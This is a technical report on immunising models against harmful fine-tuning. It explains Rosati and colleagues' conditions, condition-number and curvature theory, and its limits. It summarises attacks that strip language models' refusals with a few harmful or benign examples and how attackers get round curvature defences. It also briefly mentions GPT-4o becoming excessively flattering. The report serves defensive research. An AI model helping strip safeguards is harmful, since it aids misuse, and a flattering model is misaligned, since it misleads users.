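# Fine-tuning immunisation from vision models to large language models: what has and has not been tested

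## What immunisation against fine-tuning is meant to do

Immunisation against fine-tuning means changing a machine-learning model before release so that it is hard to train further for harmful purposes but stays useful and easy to adapt for everything else. Two lines of research use the term. *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) proposed immunisation for text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) set out what immunisation would have to achieve for large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

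Both groups worried that a developer could put great effort into making a model safe and publish it, only for someone else to train the safety out. Rosati and colleagues argue that a model is unsafe if people can easily remove its safeguards, however well it behaves at release.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and linear probing

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Developers first set these values by pretraining, which means training on a huge and general body of data. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on new, usually much smaller, data. Both rely on gradient descent. A loss function $L$ measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, the gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the parameters $\theta$ a little way in the opposite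 direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets their size. The formula does not depend on what the data are for, so the same procedure fits a model to medical notes or to phishing emails. This makes it hard to block one use and keep the other.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, which takes substantial computing resources for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs fewer. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a correction made of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses $W_0 + BA$ and only $A$ and $B$ change during training. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, that leaves about 65,000 values to train instead of almost 17 million. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the method cut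 the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. On the models tested, the results were about as good as those of full fine-tuning. LoRA made fine-tuning large models more affordable for people with small budgets, including attackers.

Linear probing freezes the whole network, uses it as a fixed feature extractor $f_\theta$, and trains only the weights $w$ of a new final linear layer $h_w$, so the prediction for an input $x$ is $h_w(f_\theta(x))$. The survey *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) does not count this as fine-tuning in the strict sense, because the network cannot adjust its internal representations to a new domain. Linear probing can still perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning. In the image experiments of *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*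 (2022), full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on data like the training data, compared with 82.9% for linear probing, and linear probing did better on most test sets that differed from the training data.

The attacker's training method matters because the clearest theory of immunisation, in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025), assumes linear probing, while attacks on language models typically use LoRA or full fine-tuning.

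### Why a little training can undo safety training

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests, using example answers or human preferences between answers. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reversed this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 US cents. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on between ten and a hundred harmful examples had a similar effect on Meta's Llama-2 chat model. Both models also complied with harmful instructions after fine-tuning on ten examples that had no explicitly toxic content and were written only to make the model put obedience first. Even ordinary instruction datasets weakened the refusals, but less.

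More recent work finds that fine-tuning on harmless data can make models much less safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that complied with almost no harmful requests on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the models then complied with 85.7% of harmful requests. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. Random examples and examples whose gradients conflicted little with safety did comparable damage, which counts against the common explanation that a few unusual, high-conflict examples are responsible.

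Guo and colleagues propose that safety training mostly controls routing. The model keeps its representations of harmful content from pretraining and learns to send them to a refusal instead of an answer. On this account, fine-tuning disturbs the last part of that route. When they read out the fine-tuned model's internal state layer by layer, the signal for refusal still rose, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and higher. A fixed opening phrase in the style of a refusal halved the rate of harmful compliance without retraining, which suggests that fine-tuning had not erased what safety training taught.

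Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, reach a related conclusion mathematically. They assume that safety depends on a small number of sensitive directions among the billions in which parameters can move. They prove that, under certain conditions, the curvature of the loss bends the path of a harmless fine-tuning run into these directions even if it starts at right angles to all of them. The proof assumes an idealised model that already meets its safety targets perfectly, so it explains how fine-tuning can damage safety but not how often it does.

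Other evidence supports this view. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects findings that safety training mainly alters the first few words of an answer, and that a single direction in a model's internal activity can control refusal. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that these studies cover selected models and settings, and do not establish that later training only ever changes a model's style. The explanations are all less certain than the fact that refusals can disappear after very little training, which is what a defence has to prevent.

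### Who controls the training

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download. An attacker can then choose the data, learning rate, number of steps and method for fine-tuning. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch off any external filter, nobody can monitor use centrally, and no one can recall the copies. When OpenAI found that an April 2025 update had made its hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering, it restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

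In fine-tuning as a service, the customer uploads a file of examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets access to the result without holding the weights. *Antibody* (2026) describes a setting in which the provider fully controls the training and the customer can influence it only through the dataset. Researchers usually model the attack as a dataset in which some percentage of the examples is harmful, by intention or by accident, and the rest belongs to a legitimate task. The provider can screen the data, change the training procedure or test the model before giving the customer access. The ten innocuous-looking examples of Qi and colleagues show that screening alone is not enough.

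According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, although existing customers can still create training jobs for some months. Microsoft documents a hosted fine-tuning service that trains a small subset of parameters using a low-rank method.

A defence that a developer builds in before release can apply both to fine-tuning services and to open-weight models, while one that alters the fine-tuning run needs a provider who controls that run. Even when a defence applies in both settings, withstanding an attack through a service is weak evidence that it would withstand an open-weight attacker. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, evaluates the two cases separately. Its default service attack uses a dataset of 1,000 examples, 20% of them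 harmful. Its open-weight attacker trains only on harmful examples and tries a range of learning rates and training lengths.

### Four conditions for an immunised model

Rosati and colleagues start from the attacker's budget. They suppose that an attacker has enough harmful data and enough computing power for some number of training steps, but not enough to train a large model from scratch. The defender decides what counts as harm, picks a measure of it, such as the score from a toxicity classifier, and sets a threshold $\phi$ for the most harm that is acceptable. A model is then immunised if it meets these conditions:

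| Condition | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Harmful fine-tuning fails or costs too much | Fine-tune on harmful data and count the steps until harmfulness passes $\phi$ |
| Stability | The model stays as useful as before | Compare its benchmark scores with those of the original model |
| Generalisation | Resistance extends to data the defender never saw | Repeat the attack with harmful examples that played no part in the defence |
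| Trainability | Harmless fine-tuning still works | Fine-tune both models on a harmless task and compare scores after a similar number of steps |

A model has strong resistance if it never passes the threshold, however long the attacker trains it, and weak resistance if passing the threshold takes more training steps than the attacker can run. Casper and colleagues think only weak resistance is realistic for open weights, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A claim of resistance therefore means little unless readers know how much data and how many steps the attackers used, and which settings they tried. Rosati and colleagues recommend testing with large datasets, many passes through them, and learning rates ranging from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it. They also recommend trying adaptive attacks, designed by someone who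 knows how the defence works.

The other conditions rule out trivial ways of passing the resistance test. Stability, for example, excludes a network that outputs noise whatever anyone does to it. Generalisation matters because a defender will almost never have the attacker's exact data. In its easier form, the attack uses new examples of the same kind of harm, while in its harder form the kind of harm changes, so that a model immunised against toxic text might have to withstand training on harmful question answering.

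Trainability is optional in this scheme, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues include it because much of an open model's value comes from adapting it, and because people with harmless projects would otherwise have a reason to break the defence. It is also the condition that makes immunisation difficult, because gradient descent treats harmful and harmless data alike, so a defence that slows training on one tends to slow training on the other.

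The framework has stated limits. It covers supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on example answers, but not reinforcement learning or direct editing of a model's weights. It also assumes that the model was safe to begin with, but people can still get harmful answers out of many models through clever prompts alone.

### Curvature as a measure of resistance

Counting training steps measures resistance from the outside. Zheng, Bai and colleagues tried to say what property of a model would make the count high, and their answer uses the shape of the loss. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at a point. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives,

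$$H = \nabla^2 L(\theta)$$

and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The condition number compares the extremes. It is the largest singular value of a matrix divided by the smallest, where the singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches space along its different axes:

$$\kappa(H) = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

The two-parameter loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(100x^2 + y^2)$ curves a hundred times more sharply along $x$ than along $y$, so its condition number is 100. A loss with a condition number of 1 is shaped like a round bowl, and gradient descent heads straight for the bottom. A large condition number stretches the bowl into a long, narrow valley, where steps small enough not to bounce off the steep walls make little progress along the nearly flat floor.

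Zheng, Bai and colleagues want the loss to be shaped like a narrow valley for the harmful task and a round bowl for the other task, although both tasks use the same feature extractor. Gradient descent is slower in a narrow valley, so this should delay an attacker. Estimates of how long the delay lasts rely on convergence bounds, which carry their own assumptions.

Their definition of an immunised model only partly matches the four conditions. The condition number must be much larger on the harmful task than it would be on the raw input data, which corresponds to resistance. It must not grow on the task the model was originally trained for, and performance on that task must hold up. These two requirements correspond to trainability and stability, but they use a single harmless task to represent all the others. Nothing in the definition corresponds to generalisation, because it refers to one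 fixed harmful dataset.

### What counts as harmful

In image work, a defender usually wants to stop a model from learning or relearning something specific. Zheng and Yeh consider a text-to-image model from which the developer has erased a concept, such as an artist's style. An attacker can bring the style back with LoRA in a few passes over a small set of pictures. They also consider an attacker who teaches the model a new concept, such as a unique object, from a handful of photographs. The setup in Zheng, Bai and colleagues is further from real misuse. They use regression or image classification on an ordinary dataset to represent the harmful task that the attacker wants the model to learn.

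In work on language models, the model often already has the harmful ability and merely declines to use it. The usual measure, such as the harmful score reported by Nguyen and colleagues, is the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model flags as harmful. A rise in this score shows that the model refuses less often, but not that it has learned anything new.

The resistance condition of Rosati and colleagues covers both teaching a model a harmful skill it lacks and removing its refusals, but the same slowdown protects a missing ability far better than it protects a refusal. Suppose a defence makes harmful training take a hundred times as many steps. An attacker who needed 10,000 steps to teach the model a new skill now needs a million, and many attackers will give up. An attacker who needed ten steps to remove the refusals now needs a thousand, which takes an afternoon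 at most for a small model.

The distinction between image and language work is not absolute. An image model with an erased style once learned that style, and LoRA restores it easily, which looks much like a chatbot losing its refusals. Language models can also lack an ability altogether, and such an ability is apparently easier to keep from an attacker than one the model has only learned to withhold. Casper and colleagues report that removing the data of whole scientific fields from pretraining seems to give durable protection, whereas filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not.

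A good result on an image classifier is weak evidence that the same defence will work on a chatbot, because the attacker trains different parts of the network, the harm is of a different kind, and the amount of training needed to cause it may differ enormously. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the original experiments on the condition-number framework covered linear and vision models but no large language models. Defences for language models have mostly been developed separately, with their own methods and measures of success. This report covers which results from one setting have been checked in the other.

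## What has been proved about slowing fine-tuning

The mathematical case for immunisation starts from a textbook result about gradient descent, which Zheng and colleagues apply to an attacker's fine-tuning run. It assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction and so has a single lowest point $w^*$. If the Hessian has condition number $\kappa$ and gradient descent runs with a suitable constant step size, then after $t$ steps

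$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|w_0 - w^*\|^2$$

Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance to the optimum by at most $1 - 1/\kappa$. Reaching 1% of the starting value takes at most 44 steps when $\kappa = 10$ and at most 4,603 when $\kappa = 1000$. For large condition numbers the upper bound is roughly $4.6\kappa$ steps, so a defender who makes the harmful task's condition number a hundred times larger raises the bound by about the same factor. Most of the later disagreement is about the fact that this is only an upper bound, so fine-tuning may take fewer steps.

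### Immunisation in a linear model

Zheng and colleagues work out the idea in a deliberately simple setting. The feature extractor is a square matrix $\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into the features $x^\top\theta$. The attacker trains a final layer $w$ by linear probing, with a squared loss. With the harmful inputs as the rows of a matrix $X_H$ and their targets in $Y_H$, the attacker minimises $\|X_H\theta w - Y_H\|^2$. Differentiating twice with respect to $w$ gives the Hessian, up to a factor of 2 that cancels in the condition number:

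$$H_H(\theta) = \theta^\top K_H\,\theta, \qquad K_H = X_H^\top X_H$$

The matrix $K_H$ records how widely the harmful inputs spread in each direction. The task on which the developer pre-trained the model has a Hessian of the same form, $H_P(\theta) = \theta^\top K_P\,\theta$. In this notation, the definition of an immunised model requires of its extractor $\theta_I$ that

$$\kappa(H_H(\theta_I)) \gg \kappa(H_H(I)), \qquad \kappa(H_P(\theta_I)) \le \kappa(H_P(I))$$

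and that the best achievable loss on the pre-training task stays about the same. Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for training directly on the raw inputs. The definition sets no threshold for "much larger".

In this setting, the defender can meet the requirement on performance with any invertible $\theta_I$, because a new final layer can undo its effect and leave the best loss on the pre-training task unchanged. The attacker's best loss on the harmful task is also unchanged, so immunisation only affects how long gradient descent takes to reach it. An attacker can also skip gradient descent, because a squared loss on a linear model has an exact solution that standard software can compute directly unless the condition number is extreme.

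The targets $Y_H$ do not appear in the Hessian, so two tasks with the same inputs but different answers have the same condition number under every $\theta$, and no extractor can slow one without slowing the other. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a set of harmful requests that one dataset pairs with refusals and another with compliant answers. The match is loose because a language model also takes the earlier words of its answer as input, so the two datasets' inputs start to differ after the first word.

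### How far the data let the two tasks separate

Whether a suitable $\theta$ exists depends on how the two datasets relate. Zheng and colleagues approach this through a formula for the Hessian's singular values:

$$\sigma_i = \sum_j \left(\sigma_{\theta,i}\,(u_{\theta,i}^\top q_j)\sqrt{\gamma_j}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma_{\theta,i}$ and $u_{\theta,i}$ are the singular values and left singular vectors of $\theta$, and $\gamma_j$ and $q_j$ are those of the data matrix $K_H$. The formula is correct only when the singular vectors of $\theta$ line up with those of the data. Otherwise it gives the diagonal entries of the Hessian in a rotated basis. If $K_H$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and $\theta$ doubles the first axis and then rotates everything by 45 degrees, the formula gives 202 and 50.5, while the true singular values are about 250.9 and 1.6. Even so, the effect of $\theta$ does depend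 on its angle to the data.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that if the singular vectors of $K_P$ and $K_H$, sorted by singular value, align perfectly, no $\theta$ can both maximise the harmful condition number and minimise the benign one. Such alignment makes immunisation impossible for some data but not all, and a short calculation shows which.

Take any direction $w$ of the final layer and write $v = \theta w$. The harmful loss curves along it in proportion to $v^\top K_H v$, and the benign loss in proportion to $v^\top K_P v$. The ratio of these two numbers always lies between a minimum $r_{\min}$ and a maximum $r_{\max}$ that depend only on the data. For every invertible $\theta$ it follows that

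$$\kappa(H_H(\theta)) \le \frac{r_{\max}}{r_{\min}}\,\kappa(H_P(\theta))$$

Under the definition, the benign condition number cannot grow, so the harmful condition number cannot exceed $r_{\max}/r_{\min}$ times the benign task's original value. The table shows how this applies to data with two input dimensions, where each pair of numbers is the diagonal of the data matrix.

| Benign data | Harmful data | Harmful $\kappa$ before | Highest harmful $\kappa$ the definition allows |
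|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 1 | 1, 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 100, 1 | 1.01, 1 | 1.01 | about 9,900 |
| 10, 1 | 100, 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100, 1 | 200, 2 | 100 | 100 |

The benign and harmful data point in different directions only in the top row. With harmful data of (1.01, 1), immunisation works even though the two datasets are perfectly aligned. Shrinking the first axis to a tenth of its size lowers the benign condition number from 100 to 1 and raises the harmful one from 1.01 to about 99. With harmful data of (100, 1), immunisation fails because the harmful data are already more stretched than the benign data along the same axis. With harmful data of (200, 2), it fails because the harmful data are a scaled copy of the benign data, so the two condition numbers are equal whatever the defender does.

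Harmful and harmless text share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so their features may spread in similar ways. That would limit how much a defender could slow fine-tuning on harmful text without also slowing it on harmless text, but the linear theory gives no estimate of this limit.

### Two regularisers and their guarantees

To find a good $\theta$, Zheng and colleagues add two regularisers to the ordinary training loss. A regulariser is an extra penalty that steers training towards a property the designer wants. The one for the benign task comes from earlier work and pushes the condition number of a matrix $S$ down:

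$$R_{\text{well}}(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|S\|_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2p}\|S\|_F^2$$

Here $\|S\|_2$ is the largest singular value, $\|S\|_F^2$ is the sum of all the squared singular values, and $p$ is the smaller dimension of the matrix. For a matrix of full rank, the penalty is half the difference between the largest squared singular value and the average one, so it vanishes when all singular values are equal. Zheng and colleagues designed the regulariser for the harmful task, which pushes the condition number up:

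$$R_{\text{ill}}(S) = \frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{2k}\|S\|_F^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_{\min}^2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of non-zero singular values. The penalty falls as the smallest singular value drops further below the average. It also falls when the whole matrix is scaled up, which leaves the condition number unchanged. A low penalty therefore indicates a large condition number only while the largest singular value stays bounded.

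A gradient step on $R_{\text{ill}}$ shrinks the smallest singular value and multiplies all the others by the same factor, slightly above 1. Singular values of 3, 2 and 1 might become 3.3, 2.2 and 0.8, which raises the condition number from 3 to about 4.1. Zheng and colleagues prove that the condition number rises at every such step if the smallest singular value is unique and the step is not too large. A step on $R_{\text{well}}$ shrinks the largest singular value instead, and the condition number falls.

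The defender can change the Hessian only through $\theta$. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply each regulariser's gradient by the inverse of the matching data matrix. With this correction, the updated Hessian keeps its old singular vectors, each singular value changes separately, and both guarantees also hold for updates of $\theta$.

The guarantees hold for each regulariser alone. During training, $\theta$ moves under both regularisers and the task loss together, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may not combine. In the aligned data with benign values (10, 1) and harmful values (100, 1), for example, the harmful condition number starts at ten times the benign one, which is the most the data allow. Any update that lowers the benign condition number must also lower the harmful one, so no single step can achieve both regularisers' aims. The theorems also do not determine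 how fast or how far a condition number moves, since it could rise at every step and still level off early. Evidence that the combination works has to come from experiments, and Zheng and colleagues did push the two condition numbers apart on image tasks.

### Why a large condition number does not prove slowness

The convergence bound limits how slow gradient descent can be, whereas a defender needs a limit on how fast it can be. The difference shows up in a loss with only two parameters:

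$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1000x^2 + y^2)$$

The quadratic loss $\frac{1}{2}(1000x^2 + y^2)$ has a condition number of 1,000. At the starting point $(1, 1)$, the loss is 500.5 and the gradient is $(1000, 1)$. One gradient descent step of size $1/1000$ leads to $(0, 0.999)$ and reduces the loss by 99.9%, to just under 0.5.

The squared distance to the optimum, which is the quantity in the bound, has only halved, and it takes 1,956 steps to reach 1% of its starting value. From $(1, 0)$ the same procedure reaches the optimum in one step. From $(0, 1)$, the slowest starting point, it needs 2,302 steps, half the number the bound allows. The condition number is 1,000 in every case, so the differences are due to the starting point.

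An attacker cares about the model's behaviour, not distances between parameters. A large condition number $\kappa$ delays the attacker if harmful behaviour depends on the flat directions, but if it depends mainly on the steep ones, a few steps will produce it however large $\kappa$ is. Because $\kappa$ alone cannot distinguish these cases, Nguyen and colleagues call a large value necessary for slow fine-tuning but not sufficient. It is necessary because when $\kappa$ is small, the bound guarantees fast convergence with a sensible learning rate.

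The assumption of a constant step size also favours the defender. In the example, a step of size $1/1000$ followed by a step of size 1 reaches the optimum exactly, because the first step removes the error in $x$ and the second then cannot overshoot in that direction. Real attackers don't have a formula that gives them the curvatures, but they can change the learning rate during a run.

Attackers can also use a different learning rate for each direction. Dividing each part of the gradient by its own curvature turns $(1000x, y)$ into $(x, y)$, and one step of size 1 then reaches the optimum from anywhere. Adam and AdamW, the adaptive optimisers usually used to train language models, only approximate this rescaling, by dividing each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Because they treat each parameter separately, they cope well with a narrow valley in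 the loss that runs along one parameter's axis, and less well with one that runs diagonally across many. Adaptive optimisers therefore weaken the argument from condition numbers without refuting it, and how much they weaken it has to be measured for each model.

### Lower bounds that also need small gradients

Nguyen and colleagues prove the kind of result a defender needs, a limit on how quickly the harmful loss can fall. They assume that every curvature of the loss lies between two positive numbers $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$, which is strong convexity again, and that the attacker runs gradient descent on the whole dataset at every step. Write $G_t = L(\theta_t) - L^*$ for the gap between the loss after $t$ steps and the lowest possible loss. If $\kappa > 2$ and the learning rate $\eta$ is at least $1/(\kappa\sigma_{\max})$ and below $2/\sigma_{\max}$, then

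$$G_t \ge \left(1-\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3t} G_0 - \left(\eta - \tfrac{1}{\kappa\sigma_{\max}}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3(t-1-i)}\|\nabla L(\theta_i)\|^2$$

A similar bound covers smaller learning rates. The term with $G_0$ is the part of the original gap that must remain, and it shrinks slowly when $\kappa$ is large. The bound subtracts the sum from this term to account for the gradients the attacker encounters during fine-tuning. If those gradients are large, the bound no longer guarantees that any of the gap remains. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a defender has to both raise the condition number and keep the harmful gradients small. They call a region with small harmful gradients a plateau.

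The formula in their paper starts the sum at $i = 1$, which leaves out the gradient at the released weights, but their proof requires it to start at $i = 0$. In the two-parameter example, starting from $(1, 1)$, the printed formula gives a loss of at least 499 after one step, but the actual loss is about 0.5. The corrected formula gives a lower limit of about −500, which is true but useless because this loss is never negative. The theorem offers no protection here because the gradient at $(1, 1)$ is far too large.

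When the attacker starts on the valley floor at $(0, 1)$, where the gradient is only 1, the corrected bound does restrict them. It stays above zero for 404 steps, by which time the actual loss has fallen by a little more than half. So the theorem can guarantee a real delay from such a start, but the guarantee ends well before the loss nears its minimum.

A small harmful gradient could also be bad news, because gradients vanish at the bottom of a valley and the model might already have learned the harmful task. Nguyen and colleagues answer with two inequalities that hold under the same assumptions:

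$$\frac{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2}{2\sigma_{\max}} \le L(\theta) - L^* \le \frac{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2}{2\sigma_{\min}}$$

A small gradient implies a small remaining gap only if $\sigma_{\min}$ is not tiny. When $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero, the gradient can be small even though the model is still far from the harmful optimum. The two parts of the BECON defence therefore support each other, since lowering $\sigma_{\min}$ is one way to raise the condition number. BECON also keeps training the model to refuse harmful requests while it flattens the harmful loss, so that the flat region forms where the model behaves safely.

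The bound depends on the gradients along the attacker's whole path, but the defender shapes the loss only near the released weights. This is not a problem if the loss is strongly convex, because the gradient then does not grow during gradient descent at these learning rates. A language model's loss is not convex, so the attacker's path can cross a flat region and then reach a steep one.

Applying the theory to a language model also requires some way to estimate curvature, because the full Hessian has as many rows and columns as the model has trainable parameters. Nguyen and colleagues divide a batch of $B$ harmful examples into groups of $M$, compute the average gradient $g_k$ of each group, and build an estimate $\hat{H}$ of the Gauss–Newton matrix, a common stand-in for the Hessian that ignores the curvature of the network itself. They show that

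$$\sigma_{\max}(\hat{H}) \ge \frac{M^2}{B}\max_k\|g_k\|^2, \qquad \sigma_{\min}(\hat{H}) \le \frac{M^2}{B}\min_k\|g_k\|^2$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is now the smallest non-zero singular value. Training can therefore enlarge the longest group gradient and shrink the shortest, which pushes the estimated condition number up.

These inequalities apply to the estimate, not to the model's true Hessian, whose extremes a handful of gradients can easily miss. The proof that the estimate is right on average requires labels sampled from the model's own predictions, but the implementation uses the actual harmful answers. A direct comparison found similar results with both. The method's terms also conflict somewhat, since one rewards a large harmful gradient for one group of examples while the plateau term discourages harmful gradients in general.

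### Weight matrices and the linear-cost limit

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study the largest curvature alone instead of the condition number. Gradient descent becomes unstable when its learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. If a defender makes the loss extremely steep in a few directions, the attacker has to use such a small learning rate that the weights hardly move in the other directions, and eventually the updates become too small to have any effect.

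A defender needs a practical way to raise that curvature, and the main theorem provides one. If the second derivatives of the loss contain a block of the form $ABC$, where $B$ is one of the model's weight matrices, then

$$\sigma_1(H) \ge c_1 c_2\,\sigma_1(B)\,\sigma_m(A)\,\sigma_n(C)$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value and $\sigma_m$ is the $m$-th largest. The values of $m$ and $n$ can be whichever make the bound tightest. The factors $c_1$ and $c_2$ are cosines that measure how well the directions one matrix stretches line up with those of the next.

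The largest singular value of a matrix is never smaller than that of any block inside it, so the proof can bound the Hessian's largest singular value from below using a single block. In a three-layer network, the block of second derivatives that pairs the first layer with the third contains the second layer's weights as a factor. A general inequality for products of matrices then gives a lower bound on the curvature of the whole loss that rises with the largest singular value of one weight matrix, unless the relevant directions are orthogonal and a cosine in the bound is zero. In a numerical check on small networks, a weight matrix with a largest singular value of 1,000 gave an average lower bound of about 309, while the Hessian's actual largest singular value averaged about 580.

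The theorem applies only to the curvature of the network's output. Rosati and colleagues extend it to the curvature of the loss by assuming that the model still fits the harmful data badly, as it typically does early in an attack. Once the model fits the data well, other terms can dominate the loss's curvature.

High curvature also does not guarantee that fine-tuning will be slow. The loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1000x^2 + 1000y^2)$ is as sharply curved as the earlier example, yet one gradient descent step with learning rate $1/1000$ reaches its minimum from any starting point. High curvature slows an attacker only if the harmful task also requires movement in much flatter directions.

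The step counts in the paper are upper limits too. For a convex loss, the standard guarantee for Nesterov's method, a faster variant of gradient descent, is that it comes within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss in at most about $\sqrt{2\beta\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2/\epsilon}$ steps, where $\beta$ is a bound on the curvature. In the two-parameter example, this guarantee gives an upper limit of 28 steps to reduce the loss from $(1, 1)$ to 1% of its starting value, but ordinary gradient descent does it in one.

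Rosati and colleagues leave adaptive optimisers out of their main analysis, arguing that the known guarantees for them are worse than those for Nesterov's method and still depend on the curvature. However, an optimiser with a worse guarantee is not necessarily slower in practice. In their experiments, a moderate increase in curvature sometimes made adaptive optimisers faster, and their method, SpecDef, relies on increases large enough to make training break down.

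The paper's most important result for open-weight models is a limit on what this kind of defence can achieve. Rosati and colleagues consider changes that can make a model's largest curvature arbitrarily high without altering its outputs. They prove that any such change must act through the weight matrices, and that an attacker can reverse its effect with resources that grow linearly with model size. If $M$ is the largest singular value among the weight matrices, an attacker with a model about $k$ times as large can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$. A value of one million falls to 1,000 with a model twice the size, and to 100 with one three times the size.

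To bring the largest singular value down to 100, an attacker needs $k = 3$ when the defender has raised it to $10^6$, and $k = 6$ when the defender has raised it to $10^{12}$. This favours the attacker, because a millionfold increase in the defender's value only doubles the $k$ required. This requirement can still put off someone with one small graphics card, but it is unlikely to stop anyone who can afford to run a model several times larger.

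The limit has conditions:

- The model is a feed-forward network, although Rosati and colleagues extend the result to other common architectures under further technical assumptions.
- The inputs are bounded, and the components between the weight matrices do not amplify signals or their derivatives by much.
- The attacker knows that the defence is there and understands how it works. Someone who fine-tunes the model by accident or with standard tools gets no benefit from the theorem.

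The linear cost is also only an upper limit. Rosati and colleagues consider cheaper attacks unlikely but do not prove that none exists.

It is less clear how many defences the limit covers. Rosati and colleagues write that it applies to any open-weight method that works by maximising the time harmful training takes. That claim requires them to rule out other ways of slowing an attacker, which they do by argument, not proof. They argue that bad local minima, which could trap an attacker, are rare, hard to find and possible to escape with added noise. Moving the released weights far from the harmful solution has not worked in earlier attempts, because a pre-trained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks. In related work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, researchers have already defeated defences that make gradients noisy or misleading. These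 are good reasons for doubt, but they do not exclude a method nobody has thought of. In an appendix, Rosati and colleagues write more cautiously that their framework does not rule out existing defences as a class.

### The disagreement over flat regions

The two language-model papers seem to conflict on whether flattening the loss helps the defender. Rosati and colleagues expect simple flattening to fail, because a flatter loss lets the attacker use a larger learning rate. But a plateau in the harmful loss is central to the defence proposed by Nguyen and colleagues.

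Rosati and colleagues are right about a loss that is flat in every direction. The loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.001x^2 + 0.001y^2)$ has tiny gradients near the optimum. Gradient descent makes almost no progress on it with a learning rate of 0.1, but reaches the optimum in one step with a learning rate of 1,000. An attacker who tries several learning rates will soon find that larger ones work.

Flatness slows an attacker only if something else keeps the learning rate down. In the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1000x^2 + y^2)$, the steep $x$ direction does this, because a constant rate above $2/1000$ makes any error in $x$ grow, while fast progress along $y$ needs a much larger one. Rosati and colleagues describe this case in their appendix and accept that it can slow training. The theorem of Nguyen and colleagues covers only learning rates below $2/\sigma_{\max}$, and their defence tries to raise $\sigma_{\max}$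 while flattening the harmful loss. Both groups therefore agree in theory that flatness in some directions slows training only if the loss is steep in others.

They disagree about whether such an arrangement can last. Rosati and colleagues examined several earlier defences for language models and found that the singular values of the weight matrices had barely changed. They suggest that these defences work by aligning the harmful data with directions that were already flat, and they call that kind of flatness fragile because an attacker can sharpen the loss again. Nguyen and colleagues regard the linear-cost limit as consistent with their analysis and say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. They also found that its protection weakens as the attacker raises the learning rate or trains for longer, as they expected from their theorem.

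The remaining question is how much work an attacker must do to remove the steep directions that hold the learning rate down. The linear-cost limit answers this for steepness that comes from large singular values in the weight matrices, but none of the theorems above answers it for steepness that comes from how particular data line up with the network.

### Which assumptions hold for a language model

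Each guarantee depends on conditions that attacks on real language models meet to different degrees.

| Assumption | Results that need it | Attacks on a real language model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear feature extractor, squared loss and linear probing | Definition and regulariser guarantees of Zheng and colleagues | Does not hold: the network is non-linear, the usual loss is cross-entropy, and attackers train internal layers |
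| Strong convexity | The convergence bound and the lower bounds of Nguyen and colleagues | Does not hold |
| Full-batch gradient descent | The same bounds | Rarely holds: attackers usually train on small random batches with AdamW, though ten examples can fit in one batch |
| A constant learning rate | The same bounds | The attacker decides |
| A limit on curvature | The step counts of Rosati and colleagues | Plausible near the released weights, but no single limit covers all possible weights |
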